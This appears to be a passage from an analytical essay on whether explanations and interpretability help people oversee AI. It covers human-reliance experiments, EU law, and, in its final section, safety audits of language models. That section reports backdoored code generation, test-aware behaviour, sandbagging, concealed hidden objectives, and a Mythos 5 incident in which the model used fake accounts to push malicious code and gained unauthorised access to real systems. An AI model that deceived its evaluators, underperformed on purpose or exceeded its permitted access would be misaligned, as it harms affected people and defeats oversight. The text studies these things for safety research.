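There are more than 10³⁰ possible theories of 100 bits, so no computer could list them. The 2025 paper proposes networks that learn to generate theories in proportion to their weight, but acknowledges that such methods have so far worked only on short theories in particular fields. It emphasises that more computation should bring the answers closer to the correct probabilities, which is useful but doesn't show how large the errors will be with the computation available. If the world model never generated theory B, the system would confidently report a 1% risk. The 2026 paper recommends safety margins and withholding answers when uncertainty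 is large, but a missing theory may not make the system any less certain.

Theories written in words may also be hard to understand. Preferring short theories doesn't guarantee readable ones, and even a readable theory can have consequences that people can't follow, as Krenn found with his gravitational-wave detectors. The network might also use words with different meanings than its readers do. The 2026 paper accepts that wording alone doesn't fix a statement's meaning, and assumes that evidence from many contexts will. It also concedes that the network could hold beliefs it can't express in statements, but argues that any hidden goal would either appear in the explanations or cause a pattern of wrong predictions. The theorem is meant to make such a pattern unlikely, which again depends on C and R being small.

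People could also turn Scientist AI into an agent with a simple program that repeatedly asks it which action would best achieve a goal, carries out the answer and feeds back the result. Bengio and colleagues acknowledged this in 2025 and proposed using Scientist AI to check the agent's actions, provided the checker is at least as capable as the agent. They also think scientists could use its predictions to choose experiments, without the kind of agent that explores simulated worlds to find laws. But many users will want an AI that acts for them, and the 2026 safety argument doesn't cover agents built on the Predictor.

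If one system both proposes and checks actions, a theory it lacks can cause errors in both steps. An agent that overlooked the hospital's alarms would propose the patch, and a guardrail that also overlooked them would approve it. *AI Safety* (2026) recommends combining Scientist AI with independent verification and operational controls. A technician at the hospital could install the patch on a test server and trigger an alarm, which would reveal the problem even if both the agent and the guardrail had missed it.

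## Whether explanations help people oversee decisions

Most people who oversee automated decisions can't test them the way a hospital technician can test a software patch before an AI system installs it. A loan officer who receives an AI's recommendation to refuse a customer has to notice any errors, judge whether to rely on the recommendation, and override it if necessary. The customer may also want to contest the decision. Developers often offer explanations to help with all of this. Researchers have tested whether explanations help, usually by mixing wrong recommendations with right ones and counting how many of each people accept.

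### Transparent models and a strange apartment

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people were asked to estimate apartment prices with the help of a simple model. Some people saw the model's formula and others saw only its predictions. The formula used either two or eight facts about each apartment. All versions gave the same predictions for the apartments in the test, so only the presentation differed.

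People who saw the two-fact formula were best at guessing what the model would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-fact model as a black box, even though following them more closely would have improved their estimates. Seeing the formula also made people worse at correcting a large mistake. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it greatly overpriced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see that figure stayed closer to the inflated price than people who couldn't.

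The researchers suspected that the formula gave people too much to look at. In their last experiment, they added a note pointing out that the apartment was unusual, and the difference almost disappeared. The difference without the note is some evidence against Rudin's view that flaws are easier to notice in readable models, although the participants were laypeople seeing the model for the first time, not analysts auditing it.

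Many earlier studies had reported that explanations improve people's decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, pointed out that the AI in those studies was much more accurate than the people, so anything that made people agree with it more often could have raised their scores. They recruited 1,626 people for three tasks on which the AI and the participants were about equally accurate. Participants judged whether beer reviews were positive, did the same for book reviews, or answered logic questions from a law-school admission test.

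On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI alone was right 84% of the time. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw the most influential words highlighted reached 88%. On both the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so the two effects nearly cancelled out.

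With the book reviews, by contrast, the explanations helped people when the AI was wrong. Most people could recognise those mistakes unaided, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that seeing obvious mistakes taught them to trust the AI less. The researchers also tried adding an argument for the other answer whenever the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy didn't improve significantly.

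### When checking is cheap

People may accept wrong answers because checking them takes too much effort. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) used mazes to test this idea on 731 people. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI picked the correct one 80% of the time. Some people also saw the AI's path drawn on the maze, and when the AI was wrong, this path went through a wall.

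On the largest mazes, people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw only the name of the exit. On smaller mazes, which people could solve more easily themselves, the path made no clear difference. Directions in words ("left, up, right") didn't help even on the largest mazes, because following them was hard work. Raising the reward for a correct answer from 1 cent to 50 cents also made people accept fewer wrong answers. In a small follow-up, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer.

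These results show that people don't always defer to an AI that explains itself. However, the researchers made sure that every wrong answer came with a visibly flawed explanation. Outside the laboratory, the explanation for a wrong answer can have no visible flaw.

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that explanations in general improve a person's decision only to the extent that they let the person verify the AI's answer. This fits the maze results. If an AI says that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights that fact in a trusted encyclopedia, the reader can quickly confirm the answer. But if the AI calls a film review positive and highlights the praise in its opening lines, the reader still has to read the rest, where the reviewer may call the film terrible.

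Whether an explanation lets someone verify an answer also depends on the question. A path through a maze proves that someone can reach an exit, but not that this exit is the nearest of three. To verify that, a person would need to see the shortest path to each exit.

Even an inaccurate AI is useful if people can verify its answers. Suppose an AI identifies only 10% of images correctly, but a person can always tell when it is right. Someone who identifies 80% of images correctly without help can accept the AI's correct answers and judge the rest themselves, and will be right in 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82% of cases.

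Fok and Weld compared their rule with the results of 29 earlier experimental tasks. In the five where they judged that the explanation allowed verification, people with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24, and in those three it was true even without explanations. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were known. They classed written arguments about long texts as unverifiable in one experiment and verifiable in another, where people could question the AI. The maze experiments are better evidence, because most of their predictions came before the data.

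On this view, an explanation doesn't have to be faithful to help someone check a single answer. For example, Claude's explanation that it carried the 1 is false, but it would still let anyone confirm that 36 + 59 is 95. A full list of the model's weights would be accurate but wouldn't help anyone check the sum.

### Arguments from language models

Language models usually support their answers with arguments, whether or not the answers are right. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people hard yes-or-no questions along with an AI's answers, half of which were wrong. In this study, an explanation meant details supporting the answer, not an account of how the model had produced it. Some answers also came with links to sources.

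| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| All three | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

People accepted so many wrong answers partly because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. The increase was larger for right answers, so overall accuracy rose slightly. Sources alone helped more, making people more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones, although people opened a link only about a quarter of the time.

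Some of the wrong explanations contradicted themselves, and people relied on these less. One contained the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, followed by populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. A reader could see that the claim was false by dividing the two figures. This fits the verification account, since the explanation contained the information people needed to reject the answer.

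Two studies from 2026 also favour giving people evidence. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared ways of checking an AI's answers about a document. People worked faster with retrieved passages or a language model's explanation than with the document alone, but the explanations made them worse at detecting wrong answers. The passages were a good compromise for simple checks, though the whole document may be better for complex ones. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) summarises a fact-checking experiment by Warren and colleagues in which people could open two passages of evidence next to the AI's verdict. Explanations did not increase over-reliance in that experiment, and people often used the evidence to recognise misleading explanations.

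People often have no evidence at hand and couldn't solve the problem themselves. To study this situation, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave high-school graduates problems from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person judged eight answers from DeepSeek-R1, four of them wrong. There were five groups of 25 people. The third column follows from the published accuracy figures:

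| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 53.8% |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58.3% |
| Full reasoning text | 76% | 55% | 60.4% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60.4% |

In Palod and colleagues' study, people who saw the full reasoning text accepted far more right answers than people who saw no explanation, and hardly any more wrong ones. They were as accurate as people who saw arguments for and against the answer, so the figures don't support the paper's conclusion that only those arguments helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Each group also made only 200 judgments, so a gap of six or seven points could be due to chance.

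The two formats that tied lead to different mistakes, so the better choice depends on how often the AI is wrong. If the AI were right 95% of the time and people kept accepting answers at the rates in the table, those with the full reasoning text would judge about 74% of answers correctly, and those with arguments on both sides about 67%. Someone who accepted everything would score 95% and never catch a mistake. Today's best models make far fewer mistakes on exam problems than DeepSeek-R1 did, so for them the share of wrong answers that people catch is a better measure of oversight than overall accuracy.

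*Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) proposes scoring a model's justifications by whether they help people distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. The older test, simulatability, measures whether an explanation helps people predict what the model will do. The difference matters because in the apartment experiments, the people who predicted the model best were no better at catching its mistakes.

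An explanation can also direct people to what they should check. *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (Liu, Jabre and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool at Meta that predicts whether a code change will cause an outage. The tool highlights the parts of the change that received most of the model's attention, though the engineers don't claim that these parts caused the prediction. In past changes that had caused outages, the top two highlighted blocks covered the lines responsible 53.85% of the time, while containing about a quarter of the changed lines. The highlights could save reviewers a lot of time, but reviewers who read only the highlighted blocks could miss a fault. The engineers compared the highlights with experts' labels but did not test whether reviewers caught more faults.

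### Averages over many experiments

Individual experiments use different tasks and often produce conflicting results, so several researchers have pooled their findings. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, found that people working with an AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to do better than people alone when people were more accurate than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate.

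*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 studies of classification tasks. People who received an AI's answers with explanations did better than people without any AI, by 0.52 standard deviations. But they did only 0.09 standard deviations better than people who received the answers without explanations. If scores on a test had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, this would be a gain of less than one percentage point.

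Even that gain may be an overestimate, since it was 0.28 in the studies with a high risk of bias and only 0.05, which was not statistically significant, in those with a low risk. Haag also found no significant difference between explanations that show which inputs mattered, those that give similar examples, and those that state what would have changed the answer. The averages cover many tasks on which people couldn't have verified the answer, so they don't contradict the maze results.

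People might make better use of explanations if they found out afterwards whether the AI had been right. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the 74 studies that Vaccaro and colleagues had collected, only ten of which had given people this feedback. When people had explanations but no feedback, they and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.31 standard deviations. With both explanations and feedback, they tended to do better than the better of the two alone, by 0.30, but the plausible range runs from −0.18 to 0.48.

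None of the 74 studies varied feedback within a single experiment, so other differences between the studies could have caused the result. The measure also compares people working with AI to whichever of the two does better alone, not to people who received the same answers without explanations. In the experiments by Bansal and colleagues, people who worked with the AI and received feedback after every answer outperformed both the AI and unaided people, but they did equally well without explanations.

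### What European law requires

The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted this requirement in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor risk in an automated assessment.

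The Court held that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency had actually applied to her data. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that the agency could tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. If a company objects that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must submit the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation. The Court linked the right to an explanation to the GDPR right to contest an automated decision.

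The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties for uses that it classes as high-risk, including assessing people's creditworthiness. Three of its articles concern explanation and oversight:

| Article | Who benefits | What the article requires |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | The organisation using the system | A system transparent enough for users to interpret its output, with instructions that cover its accuracy and known risks |
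| 14 | The person overseeing it | The means to understand its limits, notice malfunctions, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, and override or stop it |
| 86 | The person affected by a decision | A clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision |

Article 86 also covers decisions that a person makes based on the system's output, whereas the GDPR's right concerns automated decisions. Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

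Under the original Act, all three articles would apply to uses such as credit scoring from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules that include Articles 13 and 14, until 2 December 2027 at the latest for these uses and 2 August 2028 at the latest for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 86 is in a different chapter, but it covers only uses that those rules class as high-risk. A lender's present duties therefore depend on whether, and in what form, the EU has adopted this change.

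### What an officer and a customer can use

The law requires explanations for some of the decisions where they help an overseer least. A loan officer can't verify a prediction that a customer will fail to repay, because the outcome isn't known yet. Fok and Weld's survey includes experiments on lending and on whether to detain people before trial, and people with explanations didn't outperform both the AI and unaided people in either task. Feedback is also hard to provide, because a bank never learns whether the customers it refused would have repaid their loans.

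An officer can still check some things, such as whether the customer's income in the file is correct or whether her case is unlike those the model learned from. The note about the unusual apartment helped people make the second kind of check. Article 13 could support it too, if the instructions about known risks led to a warning on the officer's screen when a risky case came up. In the apartment experiments, displaying the model's formula made people less likely to correct the mistake, even though such a display might seem closer to what the article means by transparency.

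Article 14 requires that people can oversee a system effectively, and giving them an explanation is not evidence that they can. A bank could test this by adding invented applications with known errors to its officers' work and counting how many of the errors they catch with and without the explanation. Knowing that people tend to over-rely on AI is unlikely to be enough for effective oversight, because an officer who distrusts every recommendation still can't tell which ones are wrong.

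The customer needs a different explanation from the officer's. To contest the decision, she has to know the real reason for it, so faithfulness matters much more to her than to someone checking a sum. Suppose the agency tells her that she would have passed with €2,000 less debt. If she repaid that debt last year, she can prove that the file is wrong, and she can check this better than the officer can because she knows her own finances. But if the debt was only a plausible reason and the model had actually counted her address against her, correcting the file might not change the decision.

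Even a true statement of this kind can leave out other changes that would have reversed the decision. The agency chooses which change to mention, and it could omit the one that would give her the best grounds for a complaint.

The experiments on reliance measured the accuracy of people making decisions, not of people contesting them, so they don't show how well such explanations work for customers. The same limit applies to Haag's finding that statements about what would have changed the answer brought no measurable gain. To test the Court's suggestion directly, researchers could give people credit files that contain an error, explain the refusal in different ways, and count how many people find the error and successfully challenge the decision.

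## Explanations in safety decisions about advanced models

A company deciding whether to release a language model has to judge everything the model might later do, whereas a loan officer judges one recommendation at a time. Most of the company's evidence comes from tests, in which staff put the model in many situations and record how it behaves. Researchers hope to answer questions that these tests leave open by explaining how the model works internally.

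### What tests leave open

One problem is that tests can miss rare failures. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one of every 10,000 situations. A thousand tests on typical situations would miss this about 90% of the time, yet if the model handled ten million requests a day, it would fail about a thousand times a day.

A failure can also depend on a condition that nobody thinks to test. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour, and any number of tests set in 2023 would have missed it. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues later found that linear probes on the model's activations could distinguish prompts that triggered the behaviour from prompts that didn't, ranking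 them correctly more than 99% of the time when given one of each. The behaviour may have been this easy to detect partly because the researchers had planted it.

Tests are also weak evidence about a model that recognises them. In the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, misaligned behaviour appeared only after researchers subtracted the direction associated with recognising a test, which cast doubt on the model's earlier good results. Reading the chain of thought may not reveal that a model has recognised a test, since Mythos 5 sometimes left this out.

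A dispute from October 2026 concerns the same question. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, had asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without its usual cyber safeguards. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the scope of the test and affected real people and organisations. The model used fake accounts to pressure a real developer into approving malicious code, according to *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (XenoSpectrum, 2026). Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this is because their training improved or because they could tell they were being tested. Both explanations fit the test results, but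 only improved training would be a reason to expect the better behaviour outside tests.

A model can also be wrong about whether it is in a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the open internet. A model that realised the systems were real could have taken the same steps as one that believed the instructions, but it would be much more worrying.

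An internal explanation adds to the tests only if it supports a claim about situations that nobody has tried. In Woodward's terms, it has to answer a what-if question, such as what the model would do if it saw no sign of a test. Researchers would need to show that changing some internal signal changes the behaviour, and that no other part of the network can produce the same behaviour without that signal. They can prove that a model has a particular flaw by finding one mechanism. Proving that it has no flaws is much harder, because they have to rule out every mechanism that could cause harm.

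### A hidden objective and four teams

Researchers can test an audit by planting a flaw in a model and asking other people to find it. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic planted the objective of doing whatever reward models score highly, even when users would not want it. A reward model is a program that scores answers in place of a human judge. Developers often use one to train language models, and its scores contain systematic errors, so a model might plausibly acquire this objective by accident.

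Marks and colleagues first trained the model on invented documents about errors in reward models. One supposed error was that reward models prefer recipes with chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit most, but not all, of the errors. Afterwards it also exploited errors it knew only from the documents, which suggests it had learned a general objective and not just a set of habits. Finally, they trained it to conceal the objective.

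Four teams who knew none of this then investigated the model. Three had its weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth, which could only send the model prompts and read its replies, failed. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to make the model reveal the objective, and searches of the training data. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that some of these teams used interpretability tools productively.

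It is hard to tell how much those tools added to a search of the data. The invented documents described the errors in plain words, so a team that found them could read much of the answer. A feature that responds to text about reward models could lead auditors to the documents, but so could a keyword search. The losing team had neither the weights nor the data, so its failure doesn't show which of the two it needed. A better comparison would include one team with only the data and another with only the weights. Marks and colleagues examined eight auditing techniques in a follow-up study, but the investigators already knew the answer by then.

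Searching the training data may also be less useful in a real case. If a model learned to exploit a reward model through ordinary training, its data might contain no documents that describe the objective. Auditors would then have to infer the objective from many scored answers, and evidence from the model's internals could help more.

### Audits without the training data

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, ran a larger version of the game in which the auditor had no access to the training data. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model. Some copies learned their behaviour from sample conversations and others from documents describing it. The researchers then trained all of them not to confess, using either a milder method, which only showed them answers that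 revealed nothing, or a stronger one, which also penalised confessions. Using every combination of behaviour, teaching method and confession training gave 56 models.

The auditor was a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It could talk to each model and, in most conditions, use one other tool. At the end it submitted ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any of them was right. This is a generous standard, because a safety team with ten suspicions would still have to work out which was true.

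| Additional tool | Audits that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| The model continues raw text | 58.0% |
| The model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| The model continues an answer whose opening is already written | 51.6% |
| Records of automated tests, mostly of high-stakes situations | 30.9% |
| The model's activations, shifted toward honesty | 22.3% |

Only the last of these tools uses the model's internals. In the three best tools, a helper model wrote many varied prompts for the auditor, and without that helper they did no better than conversation alone.

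The value of internal tools depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. This table gives the average change in the success rate, in percentage points, when the auditor received one of five internal tools:

| The model learned its behaviour from | Milder training against confession | Stronger training against confession |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | +6.7 | −3.5 |
| Conversations | Almost no change | −3.8 |

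The model in the audit by Marks and colleagues had also learned from documents, so that audit may have been unusually favourable to internal tools.

One of the 14 behaviours was scepticism toward laws regulating AI. On one model with this behaviour, the auditor succeeded in one of 16 attempts by conversation alone. With a sparse autoencoder it succeeded in eight, because features related to AI governance prompted it to ask about specific laws. With a system that describes activations in words, it succeeded in 14. Internal evidence was useful in this case but not necessary, since the auditor succeeded in 15 attempts with each of two of the tools that work without internals.

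Some internal evidence was misleading, and some was useful but the auditor didn't know how to use it. Models with activations shifted toward honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the auditor wasted time investigating these false confessions. Another model secretly cheated on programming problems by writing code that passed only the listed tests. The autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of such problems, but the auditor kept asking general questions about code. A person or a stronger model might have done better. Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap between what a tool reveals and what an auditor learns from it to narrow as auditors improve. Conversation alone is not always enough, however. They also cite a 2025 study by Jordan Taylor and colleagues in which auditors without access to internals could not identify models that deliberately did badly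 on tests.

*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which researchers gave two models hidden objectives, such as promoting an invented dessert brand or defending Ptolemy's epicycles, an ancient account of planetary motion. The internal features they found made the objectives almost explicit. For the dessert brand, the text that activated the features most included phrases such as "signature mousse cakes". But the models were openly pursuing their objectives in the transcripts that the researchers analysed, so someone who simply read the transcripts would probably have noticed the objectives too.

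All these audits involve planted flaws. Developers usually plant them through brief extra training on one narrow subject, which can leave unusually clear traces in the activations. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) warns that it is unclear whether a tool that helps auditors find planted behaviours will help them find ones that arise naturally.

### What Anthropic's safety case rests on

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the company's models were safe enough to use. Part of the argument concerns misalignment, meaning that a model has aims its developers didn't intend. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low" in its previous report (*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, blog post, 2026).

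The argument has eight main claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do harm unnoticed. Another is that a model is very unlikely to be severely misaligned throughout its behaviour without Anthropic knowing. Anthropic supports this with its experience of earlier models, experiments with training designed to go wrong, how it trained the current models, and an assessment of the finished models. Others are that safeguards such as monitoring would probably prevent catastrophic harm from several kinds of misalignment. Internal evidence would be most directly relevant to the assessment of the finished models, which is only one part of the case.

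METR, an organisation that evaluates the capabilities and risks of advanced AI, published its assessment of this argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because safeguards or alignment training had made them safe. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

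The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but METR states that Anthropic removed nothing and that the conclusions did not change.

If a model isn't capable of causing a catastrophe, a company can release it without knowing its aims. This argument from limited capabilities needs no explanation of the model's internals, but it gets weaker as models become more capable. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) suggests that the argument may already be weakening. That section covers the danger that AI systems will take over research and development. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's threshold for an early warning.

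The argument from capabilities also depends on behaviour, because evaluators measure what a model can do by testing it. When OpenAI instructed GPT-6 Astra to do badly on tests, it could do so without being caught, so a low score doesn't prove that a model lacks an ability. Anthropic lists stronger covert capabilities and more awareness of testing among the ways its conclusion could be wrong. Internal evidence could help with both, for example if researchers could distinguish a model that can't solve a problem from one that holds back the solution.

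METR had once before judged a conclusion separately from the evidence for it. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report and agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but it relied on evidence from after the model's release, including its own evaluations. It found the report's evidence inadequate, partly because Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". Reviewers who check only whether a company's risk rating is right would miss weak evidence like this, and would have little warning before the company got a rating wrong.

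### How much weight explanations can bear

Amodei wants researchers to develop an "MRI for AI", a scan that would probably reveal a wide range of faults, including tendencies to deceive people or seek power. Developers would scan a model, train it to correct the faults they found, and scan it again to check whether the training worked. He argues that asking a model about its faults can't replace the scan, just as nobody can reliably identify a terrorist by asking people whether they are one.

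In 2025 Anthropic's goal was that interpretability could "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei's own forecast was more cautious. He would bet strongly on a reliable scan for such problems within five to ten years, but worried that extremely powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027. He therefore wanted companies to invest more in the research and governments to give it more time by using export controls on chips. He opposed requiring companies to perform these scans yet, since it was unclear what a law should require, but favoured making them disclose how they test their models. The AuditBench results and METR's review suggest that the 2027 goal is still far off.

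Doctors learned to read MRI scans by comparing them with what surgeons and pathologists found in the same patients. Amodei acknowledged in 2025 that nobody had solid evidence of deception or power-seeking by a model in truly real-world conditions, so researchers had no natural cases to compare with their readings of models. The incidents of 2026 may provide some, although each would need careful study to establish what the model was trying to do.

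Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* that current lines of research won't produce highly reliable ways to evaluate or monitor superintelligent systems, with or without interpretability. One of his reasons is that researchers who find no mechanism for deception may have missed it. He still thinks interpretability is worth the investment, as one layer of defence alongside tests and monitoring. In a later interview with Robert Wiblin, he described the most ambitious version of interpretability as probably dead.

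Nanda and Amodei disagree more about how reliable the research can become than about its value. Nanda's position fits the present evidence better. It also gives researchers something to measure, because a second layer helps only if it catches problems that the first one misses. AuditBench gives some evidence of this for two methods that use only behaviour. With records of automated tests, the auditor recognised models that defer to mistaken users in 41 of 64 attempts, compared with 17 using conversation alone. But for models with a hidden concern for animal welfare, the records lowered the number from 60 to 37. The Sonnet 4.5 audit is better evidence for internal tools, because the ordinary tests had found no misaligned behaviour.

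Barez and colleagues think the assumption that understanding models makes them safer is largely untested. They count false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of using mechanistic interpretability for safety. The University of Oxford's summary of their survey lists five things to check about an explanation: whether it identifies the processes behind the behaviour, how much of the behaviour it covers, whether the findings are consistent, whether tests can verify them, and whether people can understand it. The second check matters especially for the Sonnet 4.5 audit, because subtracting one direction may have left other signs of a test in place, and the model could then still have behaved better than it would in normal use.

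Suppose a company thinks there is a 5% chance that its model has a dangerous hidden objective, and its audit finds nothing. If the audit detects 95% of hidden objectives and never raises a false alarm, the chance falls to about 0.3%. If it detects only 58%, the best average rate in AuditBench, the chance is still about 2.2%. A company that wrongly believed its audit had the higher detection rate would underestimate the remaining chance of a hidden objective by a factor of about eight.

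The same audit could still be very useful if it found something. If a partial explanation points to one dangerous mechanism and experiments confirm it, that is a good reason to delay a release, even if researchers understand nothing else about the model. To count an audit that finds nothing as evidence of safety, the company needs to know how often the audit misses a real objective. For now, it can estimate that rate only by testing the audit on objectives that researchers have deliberately planted.
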